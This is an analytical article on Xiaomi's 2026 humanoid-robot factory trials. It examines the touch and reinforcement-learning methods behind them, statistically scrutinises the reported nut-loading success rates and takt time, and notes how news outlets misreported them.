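The real hand made ten attempts with each of the 15 objects. An attempt succeeded if the final grip was within 10 millimetres and 10 degrees of the target. The success rate was 80.7% (121 of 150 attempts) when the target was the demonstrated grip, and 59.3% (89 of 150) when targets were at random positions. After five corrections, the average error was about 5.2 millimetres and 3.5 degrees. Results were worse for objects the network had not trained on, and for objects that felt much the same in different positions, such as symmetrical ones.

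These figures come from the revised version of a paper that first appeared in September 2025. The original covered one object and needed some data from the real hand. In its three groups of trials, training in simulation alone gave success rates of 80%, 40% and 100%, and adding real data raised all of them to 100%. The revised version covers 15 objects and uses no real data, so its lower percentages do not mean the method got worse.

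The broader version was under way by early 2026. GMT8 Press' *Xiaomi's robot breaks through the tactile sensing bottleneck* dates the public announcement to 5 February. In *TacRefineNet*, a post for general readers, Xiaomi described one model that handled various car-factory parts after training purely in simulation, and claimed millimetre-level precision. An average error of 5.2 millimetres fits that description only loosely, and slightly exceeds the 5-millimetre limit Figure's robot had for placing sheet metal at BMW.

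Neither the TacRefineNet paper nor the Xiaomi-Robotics-0 paper tests the nut-loading station, and the published touch method only partly suits that job. The objects in the tests were rigidly fixed, so they stayed in place when the hand opened. A nut in a feeder might also stay in place, but one the robot had already picked up would fall. The ridges that must line up with the pin are inside the nut, so if the outside is round, the fingertips can't feel whether the nut is turned the right way. Touch could still show that the nut was tilted or had met resistance on the pin.

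Time also limits how often the robot can correct its grip. The computer takes about 100 milliseconds to process the pressure images and calculate a correction, but opening the hand, moving it and gripping again takes longer. If each correction took two seconds, five would use ten of the 76 seconds available at the line's fastest pace.

### Reinforcement learning

A model that only copies recordings is limited by their quality and number. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve through its own attempts. China EV Home reports that Xiaomi combined reinforcement learning with a VLA for the factory work. According to the same report, Xiaomi says this reduced the need for teleoperation recordings and helped the robot adapt to new tasks.

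Xiaomi links its account of the factory work to a September 2025 paper, *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, in which Jin, Wang and colleagues trained a robot to handle bolts scattered on a table. The robot had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and fit it into a partly hidden slot, with millimetre precision at each stage. This is the closest of Xiaomi's published experiments to the nut station. But the robot was a single arm with seven joints, and the VLA was Octo, a much smaller model with 0.27 billion parameters that was developed outside Xiaomi.

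Training began with 20 human demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while a second network, the critic, learned to estimate how likely a movement was to lead to success. The main control network learned from two signals at once:

L = λ₁ × (difference from the human's movement) − λ₂ × (expected reward)

Training minimises *L*, so the first term leads the robot to imitate and the second to earn the reward. Imitation had a weight of 1.0 and reward 0.1 during the demonstrations, and both had a weight of 0.5 during practice.

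A person watched the arm and corrected its mistakes with a hand controller. The software turned each correction of more than a millimetre into a short instruction, such as "move to the right". Another network learned what movement should follow each instruction, so that a person could later guide the arm with words alone.

After 101 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in all 25 trials of each task. Without the additional network, the average success rate was 86.7% after 128 minutes. A method that learned only by imitating human corrections reached 25.3%.

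The robot succeeded in all 25 attempts, but some successes may have involved human help because an operator could give it corrective instructions during testing. The test was also small enough that a robot with a true success rate of 89% would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

Longer sequences were much less reliable. The robot completed all three stages for a single bolt in nine out of ten attempts, but for four bolts in a row in only five out of ten. Four bolts require 12 operations, so a 50% success rate for the whole sequence would imply about 94% for each operation if the operations were independent and equally likely to succeed. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors that built up while the robot was fitting bolts into a slot it could not see clearly.

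When the researchers moved the trained model to a second arm of the same kind, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. They attributed the drop mainly to differences in how the arm was installed and in the background. Training on both arms together raised the success rate to nearly 100% in only 47 minutes. Still, a company that wants many robots could not assume from this experiment that software that worked on one would work on the next.

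For the factory robots, Xiaomi seems to have applied the same kind of training to its newer model. China EV Home reproduces a diagram in which a vision-language model and a diffusion transformer, the two parts of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, train together with a critic. According to Xiaomi, the reward combines data from cameras, touch sensors and joint readings. This makes sense for placing a nut on a pin, because a camera may not clearly show whether the nut has gone all the way down. Xiaomi has not published a controlled comparison showing how much reinforcement learning helped at the station.

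### Whole-body control

When a humanoid reaches forward, its centre of mass shifts, and its legs and hips have to compensate. Xiaomi uses two kinds of controller for this, and its block diagram includes a module that selects between them.

One controller calculates the movement of the whole body by quadratic programming, which finds the smallest squared error within fixed limits, such as the maximum force a motor can produce. Xiaomi ranks the controller's priorities as balance, safety, the task, and then everything else.

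A controller of this type follows its priorities in strict order. The top priority is a set of equations, A₁x = b₁, where *x* contains the commands to the joints. The controller first finds the commands that satisfy these equations as closely as possible. For the next priority, it may add only changes Δx for which A₁Δx = 0, so that the first result stays the same. If a nut is too far away to reach safely, the hand therefore stops short and the robot stays upright. A controller that weighed the goals against each other might lean the robot too far if the task had enough weight.

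China EV Home reports that the controller takes less than a millisecond for each calculation. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 used 30 steps a second in its tests, and at that rate the controller could recalculate the robot's posture more than 30 times between steps. It can therefore respond to a slight loss of balance long before the VLA produces a new movement.

The other controller is a network that learned to balance through reinforcement learning. Xiaomi trained it in simulation, where robots can fall repeatedly without breaking. The training used many simulated robots in parallel and, according to the company, included billions of random disturbances and failures. Xiaomi then transferred the network to the real robot without further training.

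Xiaomi does not appear to have published a paper on either controller. Its description gives no figures for how often the robot stumbles, how hard a push it can withstand or how much its hands sway while it balances. The sway matters most for fine work, because a movement of a few millimetres at the hip can carry through to the fingertips. The fixed arms in Xiaomi's published tests did not have to correct for this sway.

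## The three-hour trial of March 2026

Xiaomi announced the trial on 2 March 2026, but reports of it do not include the date of the three-hour run. 钟 (2026) writes in *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, that Xiaomi began testing humanoids on the production line in Yizhuang in 2025, so the run may have happened weeks or months before Lei Jun described it.

### From Lei's post to the CNBC interview

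Lei's post appeared on WeChat that afternoon, according to Monika in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots go into operations on auto factory floors*. Its claims were fairly modest. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) reports that the robots had "initially achieved autonomous operations" in jobs such as loading nuts and carrying boxes of material. In *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant*, Ma (2026) quotes Lei as admitting that they might still look "clumsy".

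The same day, Xiaomi published the 90.2% two-sided success rate over three hours and the 76-second takt time. It gave no figures for the boxes. Benzinga's *Tesla Rival Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot* (2026) traces the published figures, through the car news site CnEVPost, to Xiaomi's post on the social network Weibo. Xiaomi's engineers also wrote a technical article that describes the station and some typical failures.

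Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, then discussed the trial with the American business channel CNBC at the Mobile World Congress, a trade show in Barcelona. Villpress dates the interview to 4 March. Lu said the hardest part of bringing robots onto the line was keeping up with its pace, and that the two humanoids could. Lu also played down their role, saying they "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns" (quoted by Wilkins in *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*).

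Lu's summary of the result was less precise than Xiaomi's data. Stock Alarm's *Xiaomi trials humanoid robots in its EV factory* reports it as "90% of the work in three hours". Several English-language outlets used this version, and some combined it with the figures from 2 March.

### One cycle at the station

Two robots worked at the station, almost certainly one on each side. China EV Home and Xiaomi's engineers describe a single robot, but the image China EV Home prints beside the success rate shows two. Lu also spoke of two, and Wilkins describes two at opposite ends of the line in Xiaomi's video. If each robot loaded one side, the 90.2% success rate is for both robots combined.

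辛 (2026) writes in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* that at this stage the robots stood in one place while they worked. At Spartanburg, by contrast, Figure 02 walked between the parts racks and the welding fixture in every cycle. Xiaomi's robots still had to balance while they moved their arms, but the trial did not show whether they could carry parts around a busy workshop.

In each cycle, a robot carried a nut from the feeder to the fixture, lined it up with the locating pin, lowered it and let go. Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task* mentions a conveyor belt where Xiaomi describes a slide table, but both accounts attribute the tightening to the station's equipment.

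Most of the difficulty comes in the last few millimetres. The ridges inside the nut let it slide over the pin only at certain angles. Xiaomi has not said how many ridges there are, but a nut with 20 evenly spaced ridges would fit at 20 angles, 18 degrees apart, so the robot would never have to turn it more than 9 degrees. Finding out which way to turn it is harder, because the hand and the pin hide the ridges from the cameras. A person would probably press lightly and twist until the nut dropped into place.

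The robot also holds the nut a little differently each time. Even if the hand returns to the same position above the pin, the nut may be turned, tilted or slightly off-centre. A purpose-built machine can largely avoid this with a gripper shaped to fit the nut, but a general-purpose hand has to correct the error after gripping it.

The pin's magnetism makes that correction harder. The magnet is presumably there to keep the nut in place after the robot lets go. But magnetic attraction grows rapidly as the gap closes, so the pull is strongest when the robot is making its finest adjustments, and it can drag the nut to one side or twist it between the fingers.

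China EV Home reproduces Xiaomi images of successful placements. In some, the nut went straight onto the pin. In others, the hand had to turn it, shift it sideways or bring it in at an angle, and some placements needed a second adjustment. The robots could therefore correct at least some poor initial positions without help.

Xiaomi's article also describes how placements failed. Sometimes the ridges did not line up with the pin, and the nut jammed partway down. Other times, the varying grip and the magnetic pull left the nut loose on the pin or made the robot miss the pin. A sensor should detect a missing nut fairly easily, but a loose or half-seated one may look correct until the tightening equipment starts to drive it in.

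### What the 90.2% covers

Xiaomi defines the success rate as successful installations divided by total attempts (World Trade Scanner, *Xiaomi Tests Self-Developed Humanoid Robots in Car Production at Barcelona Mobile Congress*, 2026). Since the 90.2% rate covers both sides, an attempt seems to mean one cycle of the whole station rather than one nut.

The success rate is the share of the robots' own attempts that placed a nut correctly. If a robot made 50 attempts and 45 succeeded, its success rate would be 90% whether a person would have made 50 attempts in that time or 200. The phrase "90% of the work" could easily be taken to mean instead that the robots loaded 90% as many nuts as people would have in the same time.

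News coverage confused the robots' success rate with the share of work they completed. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Trials Humanoid Robots at China EV Factory Assembly Line* reports that the two robots could complete 90% of "assigned work" within three hours. Wilkins writes that they completed 90.2% of the work. Villpress combines both versions, as if the robots had done 90% of the station's work and also achieved a 90.2% success rate. Lu was very probably rounding the success rate, since the percentage, the three hours and the two robots all match Xiaomi's data. Xiaomi's definition is the one to use, and it does not compare the robots with a human worker.

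Sources also differ on which jobs the figure covers. TechRepublic writes that during the three-hour shift the robots handled tasks such as installing nuts and moving material. Xiaomi's technical article links the three hours and the success rate only to the nut station. It lists box handling and badge fitting separately, as pilot stations that the company was still setting up.

World Trade Scanner adds a fourth job, removing protective film, and reports Xiaomi's statement that the robots had done all four on the production line. That may be true in that a robot had done each job at least once. Robotics and Automation News (2026) lists a "toilet bin handling workstation" among the pilots, almost certainly a mistranslation of "tote bin", meaning the boxes. Xiaomi published no success rate, speed or running time in March for any job except loading nuts.

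Success rates for different jobs are also hard to compare. Wilkins mentions a February pilot in which the British firm Humanoid reported a success rate above 90% for stacking totes, which is close to Xiaomi's figure. But a tote is large and easy to grip, and Humanoid's robots stood on a stable base. Xiaomi's robots had to fit a small part over a pin while balancing on two legs, so a similar rate was harder to achieve.

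Xiaomi reported that the robots met the 76-second takt time, but its engineers also said that production pace still needed a breakthrough before humanoids could spread to other industrial jobs, as did the pass rate, whole-body coordination and the efficiency of the hands. These statements could both be true if the nut station was one of the easier places to keep up.

### Nuts in a casting, not wheels on a chassis

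Several outlets described the robots' job incorrectly. Assembly Magazine (2026) says they worked on a "chassis production line". Wilkins writes that they applied lug nuts to a vehicle chassis, and Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as ‘Interns’* also mentions lug nuts. World Trade Scanner says they tightened "screw nuts" on car floors.

The nuts in the trial appear to have been for the car's floor panel, rather than lug nuts, which hold the wheels on. Xiaomi's technical article refers to nuts for the floor panel after casting, and nothing in its description involves wheels. Humanoid.guide and Benzinga both place the robots in the die-casting workshop, and Benzinga's information goes back to Xiaomi's own Weibo post. 钟 reports that when Xiaomi gave its robots jobs in the logistics area of the final assembly workshop in July, it presented those stations as new, which also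 suggests that the March trial took place elsewhere.

"Chassis" may be a loose translation of "floor". Assembly Magazine, for instance, correctly describes the robots taking nuts from a feeder and placing them on a fixture for tightening. Reports that the robots tightened the nuts are more misleading, because the station's machinery did that work.

The difference affects how impressive the trial was. To tighten a nut, a standing robot would have to hold a tool, resist the twisting force and stop at the right tightness. Xiaomi's robots did none of this, although they still had to line the nut up precisely.

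A mistake on a casting would also be much less serious than a badly fitted wheel nut on a finished car. If a nut failed to seat, the factory could in principle set the casting aside or repair it before it went into a car.

Robotics and Automation News notes that Xiaomi did not specify which vehicle the factory was assembling, so it is not clear which car the castings were for. The March reports also do not establish whether the castings from those three hours went into cars that Xiaomi sold. Lu said the robots were not doing an official job, which suggests some caution about calling the trial ordinary production.

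### Which robot Xiaomi used

Assembly Magazine and Outlook Business identify the robots as CyberOne, the humanoid that Lei presented in 2022. Robotics and Automation News writes only that Xiaomi "appears to be using related technologies". Xiaomi's technical article doesn't name a model.

The original CyberOne is an unlikely candidate because it had only 21 degrees of freedom in its whole body. The robots in the trial had touch sensors in their fingertips, and Xiaomi's engineers credited part of the result to TacRefineNet, the company's program for correcting a grip by touch. Xiaomi had developed that program on a hand with six motors. If the factory robots had similar hands, the two hands would have taken up 12 of CyberOne's 21 degrees of freedom, leaving nine for the arms, legs and trunk. A walking humanoid typically needs about 12 for its legs alone. Xiaomi must have either rebuilt CyberOne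 substantially or, more likely, used a newer robot.

That newer robot may have been an early version of the one Xiaomi showed in August, but there is too little evidence to be sure. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) reports that Xiaomi had tested the August model on nut installation during roughly four months in the factory. Four months before August is April, which is too late for the trial. But Xiaomi was already describing the robots' internship as four months long in mid-July, so eWeek may have repeated an old figure.

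Some reports call the robots CyberOne, probably because it was the only humanoid Xiaomi had presented to the public by then. The name could mislead readers into assuming that CyberOne's specifications apply to the factory robots.

### What Xiaomi did not disclose

Xiaomi gave a percentage without the number of cycles behind it, though it must have had that number to calculate the rate. eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* listed completed cycles among the basic statistics that would help to distinguish a trial from a showcase. Xiaomi also did not say how many nuts each robot placed per cycle, so it is hard to judge how busy the robots were. Nor did it say whether every cycle finished within 76 seconds or only the average one did.

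Sources conflict on whether humans had to intervene. World Trade Scanner reports that the robots completed their tasks "without human intervention". tech360.tv's *Xiaomi Tests Humanoid Robots in Car Plant, Plans Large-Scale Deployment* repeats the claim, but the two articles share so much wording that they evidently draw on the same report, which tech360.tv credits to the South China Morning Post. They therefore count as one piece of evidence. eWeek, by contrast, wrote that Xiaomi had not said how often operators had to step in.

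Almost one cycle in ten failed, so it is hard to see how nobody stepped in at all. If a nut jammed on the pin, it had to be removed before the next cycle. The robot may have done this itself, as Xiaomi's images of second adjustments show that it could correct some errors. "Without human intervention" may also have meant only that nobody steered or restarted the robots, while a worker nearby freed the jammed nuts.

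The success rate also depends on how Xiaomi counted retries. The images of successful placements suggest that it counted a nut as correctly placed even if the hand had to adjust it twice. That seems fair, because a person loading nuts would make the same small corrections. But a robot might also drop a nut, fetch another and place that one correctly. Xiaomi did not explain whether it would count this as one success or as a failure followed by a success. Counting it as one success would give a higher rate.

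Xiaomi also gave few details about the failed cycles. It described the types of failure but did not say how common each was, whether the tightening equipment stopped when a nut was missing, whether a worker finished the job by hand, or whether any castings had to be scrapped. These outcomes differ widely in severity. A missing nut is a nuisance if a worker replaces it in a few seconds, whereas a nut driven in crooked could damage the casting.

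Xiaomi published the results of one three-hour run. If its engineers chose the best of many such runs on different days, 90.2% would overstate what the robots normally achieved. The figure would be more informative if the run was typical or the first one that long. Lei wrote that the robots' results were steadily improving, but gave no earlier figures. eWeek pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the robots would perform as well under different lighting, with slightly different parts, in a more cluttered workspace or after months of wear.

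## What 90.2% and 76 seconds say about human pace

In March 2026 commentators disagreed about how the pace of Xiaomi's robots compared with that of humans. Lu Weibing told CNBC that a new car left the line every 76 seconds and that the two robots "are able to keep up our pace". TechRepublic took this to mean that the robots had to move at "human speed, or faster". Wilkins, quoting the same interview, thought 76 seconds looked slow and wrote that two people could "undoubtedly" do the job faster. asiabits' *Xiaomi robot interns in the EV factory* called the 90.2% success rate respectable but considered a 10% error rate too high for a fully autonomous fleet.

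Lu and Wilkins can both be right, because a robot can keep up with a line and still be much slower than a person.

### Keeping up with the line

The factory works on many cars at once, and each station has 76 seconds for its share of the work, so a robot that takes 76 seconds is keeping up. RoboHorizon's *Xiaomi Robot Hits 90% Success Rate* treats 76 seconds as the time the robots took, and its headline adds that the robot is "still slower than the factory". The article describes it as sobering that one small job took as long as the factory needs to produce a whole car, but no car is built from start to finish in 76 seconds.

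The robots' actual cycle time is unknown. China EV Home reported that, according to Xiaomi's data, they met the line's fastest requirement of 76 seconds. That figure is only an upper limit, so they may have taken 75 seconds or 40.

TechRepublic's conclusion doesn't follow either. The line's pace matches a person's only at a station where a person needs the whole takt time. Suppose a worker loads the nuts in 20 seconds and a robot takes 70. Both finish within the takt time, so the line's output is the same with either.

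The difference is that the worker can use the other 56 seconds for other jobs. Engineers who plan a line usually try to give each worker enough small jobs to fill most of the takt time. The same worker might also check the casting and refill the nut feeder, for 70 seconds of work in all. If robots needed three and a half times as long for each job, the factory would need three or four of them to replace that worker. But if loading nuts is the only job at the station, the slower robot is just as useful as the worker.

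### How long a person might take

Neither Xiaomi nor its critics appear to have published how long a human takes at the nut station. Wilkins based his judgement on the 76 seconds and a company video in which the robots worked "gingerly". The 84 seconds at Spartanburg can't serve as a human benchmark, because it was Figure's target for its robot.

Xiaomi compares its robots with the pass rate of people at this station, so people have done the job, presumably without holding up the line. If so, they also take 76 seconds or less. This is the only clue to their pace, and it doesn't show whether people or robots are faster, because the robots have the same upper limit.

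A rough estimate depends on how many nuts each side needs, which Xiaomi has not disclosed. A person can probably pick up a nut within arm's reach and twist it down over a pin in about five seconds. With one nut on each side, two people would finish in five seconds, and one person might manage both sides, so the robots could be 15 times slower than people and still meet the 76-second takt time. With ten nuts on each side, two people would need about 50 seconds, and the robots would have to place a nut on each side every 7.6 seconds, which is fairly close to human speed. Xiaomi's video and its engineers' description of repeated adjustments make it likely that Wilkins is right, but they don't show how large the difference in speed is.

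The nearest published comparison is for another company's robot. In a Financial Times interview carried by The Irish Times as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), Michael Tam of UBTech said the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human. If the same ratio held at Xiaomi's station and the robots used all 76 seconds, a person would take between 23 and 38 seconds. This is only an illustration, because Tam was talking about jobs such as stacking boxes, and productivity may include errors and stoppages as well as speed.

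MERICS's *UBTech* concludes from Tam's figure that humanoids are still in an early phase of prototyping. TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports Tam's more optimistic suggestion that 80% of human efficiency could be enough because robots need no breaks or holidays. At a station tied to the line, though, a robot can't make up for a slow cycle by working through breaks.

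### What about 14 failures can show

Xiaomi didn't publish the number of cycles in the trial, but it can be estimated from the takt time. Three hours is enough for about 142 cycles of 76 seconds. At a 90.2% success rate, about 128 succeeded and 14 failed, which is about one failure every 13 minutes.

These can't be the exact numbers, because 128 out of 142 is 90.1%, not 90.2%. One combination that fits is 129 successes in 143 cycles, which would take three hours and one minute. The robots may also have worked at a different pace. If they had to wait for a single casting machine that made one rear floor every 100 seconds, the time CarNewsChina reported in 2024, they ran only about 108 cycles and failed about 11 of them.

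With so few cycles, luck could have moved the result by several percentage points. The usual measure of this is the standard error, where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of cycles:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.902 × 0.098/142) ≈ 0.025

The standard error is therefore about 2.5 percentage points, and going roughly two standard errors either way gives a 95% range of 85% to 95%. The Wilson interval, a version of this calculation that works better for small samples and rates near 100%, gives 84% to 94%. The station would have had about a one in 40 chance of doing at least this well if its true success rate were 84%, and about the same chance of doing this badly or worse if the rate were 94%.

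In a factory that makes 1,000 cars a day, that range means 60 to 160 failed cycles a day. The true range may be even wider, because the calculation assumes that each cycle is independent. If several failures had a common cause, such as a sensor that drifted for half an hour, the trial provided less information than 142 separate attempts would.

The three-hour run provides even less evidence about breakdowns. Xiaomi describes it as continuous, so neither robot seems to have stopped for long. A mean time between failures of less than an hour is therefore unlikely, because a station that broke down at random, once an hour on average, would have had about a 5% chance of completing the run without a breakdown.

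The success rate for one side was probably higher than 90.2%. If the two sides were equally reliable and failed independently, each would have succeeded in about 95% of cycles. With one nut on each side, the robots would have placed about 270 of 284 nuts correctly, and almost every failed cycle would have had one nut placed correctly and one not. If the two sides always failed together, perhaps because the casting or slide table was out of position, each side's rate would be 90.2%. The failures Xiaomi's engineers describe mostly involve a single nut and its pin, so independence is the better assumption.

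The two-sided rate still matters most to the factory, because a casting with one bad nut needs attention. If a car passed through ten stations, each with a 90.2% success rate, all ten would succeed only 36% of the time (0.902¹⁰), so nearly two cars in three would have at least one fault. For 99% of cars to get through without a fault, each station would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. A factory could hardly run a whole line of stations at 90.2%, though it can manage with one if a worker watches it closely.

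### What a failed cycle costs

The simplest way to deal with failures is to keep a person on standby. eWeek points out that factories usually introduce automation this way, with one narrow task and people nearby to handle exceptions. If a worker needed 30 seconds to free a jammed nut and seat it properly, the 14 failures would take seven minutes of the three hours. The worker would be idle for the other 96% but couldn't go far, because the next casting would be on its way.

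The factory saves labour only if one person watches several nut stations, since someone watching a single station could load the nuts instead. Ten stations with the March failure rate would occupy one worker for about 70 minutes in every three hours. Failures come at irregular times, though, so two or three stations would sometimes need attention at once, and some would have to wait.

If nobody fixes the nut in time, the factory has to repair the casting later. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* says a badly placed nut can lead to cross-threading, incomplete tightening and damage to the component. In cross-threading, the nut goes in at an angle and cuts its thread crookedly. At 1,000 cars a day, the March failure rate would produce about 98 faulty castings. At five minutes each, the repairs would take one person about eight hours, a full shift. Damage beyond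 repair would cost much more, because this one casting replaces 72 stamped parts.

Stopping the line could be the most expensive outcome. Xiaomi doesn't appear to have published what a minute's stoppage costs at the Beijing plant, but if each of the 14 failures stopped the whole line for a minute, the factory would lose about 11 cars in three hours, or 8% of its output at the fastest pace. Such stoppages are unlikely at the nut station, because the factory's store of finished castings could supply the line during a short stop. The same failure rate would do more harm in final assembly, where a fault can hold up the car itself.

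Failures also weaken Lu's claim about pace, which is true of the robots' movements but may not be true of the station's usable output. If the robots took 76 seconds per cycle and the factory set the faulty castings aside, the station produced about 128 good ones in three hours, or one every 84 seconds. That is about 43 an hour, which is enough for the 40 cars an hour that Nepori and CarNewsChina reported but less than the 47 the line needs at its fastest. To reach 47, the robots would have to work quickly enough to leave time for a second attempt, or a person would have to correct their mistakes before the next casting arrived.

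### Ten thousand successes in a row

Lei Jun's own standard was much higher than anything the robots had achieved. Ma translates it as "10,000 consecutive successes". Taken literally, it implies a failure rate that is easy to calculate. If *q* is the chance that a cycle fails and the cycles are independent, the chance of 10,000 successes in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. For an even chance:

(1 − q)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5, so q ≈ 0.693/10,000 ≈ 0.00007

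That is about 7 failures in 100,000 cycles. The robots' failure rate in March, 9.8%, was about 1,400 times higher. At that rate, a station averages about nine successful cycles between failures, and its chance of 100 successes in a row is about one in 30,000.

Checking that a robot had reached Lei's standard would also take a long time. At 1,000 cars a day, 10,000 cycles take ten days. Even a perfect run of that length wouldn't be conclusive, because a station that failed an average of three times in 10,000 cycles would still have about a 5% chance of completing one. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 7 in 100,000 would take about 43,000 cycles without a failure, or six weeks of production.

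Human workers don't meet the standard of 10,000 successes in a row either. In July 2026 Xiaomi reported a 98% success rate for its robots and, according to TechNode, put the gap to human workers at one percentage point, so the human success rate at the nut station is about 99%. At that rate, a worker has practically no chance of meeting the standard.

Lei was probably speaking loosely. His number makes more sense for the cars that leave the factory than for a single station, because a factory also relies on sensors, inspectors and repairs. If workers misplace nuts in 1% of cycles and a later check catches 99% of those faults, about 10 faulty castings in 100,000 get through, which is close to Lei's standard. With the robots' March failure rate, the same check would let through about 98 in 100,000. It would have to catch more than 99.9% of the faults to bring that down to seven. More reliable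 robots would reduce repairs and the burden on inspection.

Xiaomi doesn't seem to have answered its critics directly, but it had already conceded much of their case. Lei presented the work as an internship from the start, and Lu called the robots "interns" in the interview that Wilkins and TechRepublic quoted. Xiaomi's engineers wrote in their technical article that the robot still had to develop from an "apprentice" into a "full-time worker".

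Comparing the robots to interns is a fair reply to the criticism that one attempt in ten failed, since people expect interns to need supervision. It is less convincing on speed, because Lu claimed the robots could keep up and Xiaomi released no human time for comparison. It also slightly overstates the robots' ability, as a human intern would probably learn to load nuts within a day.

钟 reports that by July Xiaomi was describing its robots as one percentage point away from becoming regular staff. This gives their internship a more definite end, with the human pass rate as the threshold. That threshold is sensible for replacing a person at one station, but it allows about 140 times as many failures as Lei's standard of 10,000 successes in a row.

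## From 90.2% to 98% and an eight-hour shift, April to November 2026

Xiaomi next released figures from the factory on 14 July 2026, four months after the announcement of the three-hour trial. The two-sided success rate for nut loading had risen to 98%, and humanoids had started two other jobs there. In August the company showed a new CyberOne, and in November it reported that its robots had worked an eight-hour shift at one of the new stations.

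### Nut loading at 98%

According to Xiaomi, the robots' pass rate of 98% was now one percentage point below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 99%. At those rates, the robots failed about twice as often as people, in 2% of cycles compared with 1%.

| | Success rate | Failed cycles per 1,000 | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, March | 90.2% | 98 | 13 minutes |
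| Robots, July | 98% | 20 | 63 minutes |
| People | 99% | 10 | 127 minutes |

The times assume that the station runs continuously at the line's fastest takt time, 76 seconds. At a failure rate of 2%, for example, the average time between failures is 76/0.02 = 3,800 seconds, or 63 minutes.

Even so, failures fell by about four-fifths between March and July. The ten stations would occupy one worker for about 14 minutes in every three hours at the July failure rate, compared with about 70 minutes at the March rate.

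Xiaomi again did not publish the number of cycles. If the 98% came from another run of about 142, three cycles failed instead of 14, and the same calculation as for March gives a range of 94% to 99%. Luck is unlikely to explain an improvement that large. But that run would be too short to show that the robots were still behind people, because a worker with a true pass rate of 99% would have a one in six chance of failing at least three times in as many cycles. Telling 98% from 99% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 800 cycles, or 17 hours at the fastest pace.

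The human figure may also measure something slightly different. The robots' 98% is the rate at which both sides succeed, but Xiaomi calls the human figure a pass rate, and reports do not specify whether it covers both sides together or each nut separately. If it covers each nut, and each side takes one, people get both sides right in about 98% of cycles (0.99 × 0.99), a rate the robots had already matched.

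Xiaomi credits the improvement to four months of repeated refinement, but does not say how much came from the hands, the control model or the station. One plausible contributor is what 辛 calls an "active compliance strategy". When a part will not go in, the robot senses the resistance, changes its posture slightly and tries again, instead of repeating a fixed movement. 辛 describes this method for the new side-cover job, but it would also suit a nut jammed halfway down a pin.

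A robot can also succeed more often by working more slowly, so the 98% would be more informative with a cycle time. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi gave no cycle time, running time or level of autonomy in July, and did not name the robot. The 76-second cycle time comes from the March trial, though some headlines present it and the 98% as if Xiaomi had measured them together. The robots may well have kept to 76 seconds in July too, since Xiaomi would have had little reason to run them at a pace the line couldn't use.

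Xiaomi did not report interventions either. Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that it is unclear what counted as an error and whether the 98% success rate allows for rework or human help, and that nobody outside the company has reviewed the figure. Parolari (2026) writes in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that people still had to step in, but does not say how many times.

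### Sorting side covers and folding parts boxes

Xiaomi chooses stations that ordinary automation is unlikely to take over within one or two years, according to ITBear's *小米机器人“非遥操”路线揭秘* (2026). That favours jobs that need touch or involve flexible parts. The first of the two new jobs, sorting side covers for the centre console (the unit between the front seats), meets both criteria. The covers are long, black and made of soft plastic, so they bend in the hand and slip easily.

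辛's account from July and QbitAI's *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026), from November, together give the steps:

1. A self-driving cart brings a box of covers to the station.
2. The factory's computer system sends the robot the type of cover it needs and the number of the slot where that cover belongs, so the robot doesn't have to read a paper list.
3. The robot takes the cover out of the box. If the cover is at the far side, the robot leans forward and holds the edge of the box with one hand to keep its balance.
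4. It turns to a rack with several shelves and adjusts the cover in its hand until it lines up with the slot.
5. It slides the cover in. The slot is narrow, so a small error makes the cover stick. The robot then pulls it out a little, changes the angle of its wrist and tries again.

The sorting presumably lets workers on the line take the right cover for each car without looking for it. The job is more demanding for a robot than nut loading, where the humanoids stood in one place and handled identical metal parts.

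The second job is folding empty parts boxes so the factory can send them back for reuse. One robot sets a box down in front of another, which folds it. The factory system updates each robot on what the other has finished, so the second doesn't reach for a box before it arrives.

Xiaomi reported a 90% success rate for both jobs, but the reports do not define an attempt, so it is hard to say what the rate means for the factory. If a robot had to place two covers for each car and succeeded with each 90% of the time, it would place both correctly for only 81% of cars. The rate would also be less impressive if Xiaomi counted a cover that went in on the third try as a success.

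TechNode describes the side-cover work as the first time a humanoid has handled flexible parts continuously for a long period in a car factory. Xiaomi's evidence, released in July, was an uncut 15-minute video. At one cover every 76 seconds, the video would show about 12 placements, and a robot with a 90% success rate would have a better than one in four chance of getting them all right. The video is therefore good evidence that the robot could do the job repeatedly, but weak evidence of its reliability.

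辛 goes further and puts Xiaomi level with Figure, whose Figure 03 had started sequencing parts at BMW's Spartanburg plant about two weeks earlier. 辛 even rates the Xiaomi robot as steadier because of the 15-minute video, but a longer video shows only that Xiaomi released more footage. The tasks are similar, and Xiaomi's 90% is more informative than anything known about Figure 03's performance. But the two robots can't be ranked, because Figure and BMW published no success rate or speed for theirs.

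### The new CyberOne

Xiaomi unveiled its new humanoid on 19 August at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. It has the same name as the 2022 robot, CyberOne (Tieda in Chinese), but little else in common with it. The new robot is about 1.70 metres tall, 7 centimetres shorter than the original, and weighs 66 kilograms. It has 66 degrees of freedom, up from 21, and about half of them are in its hands.

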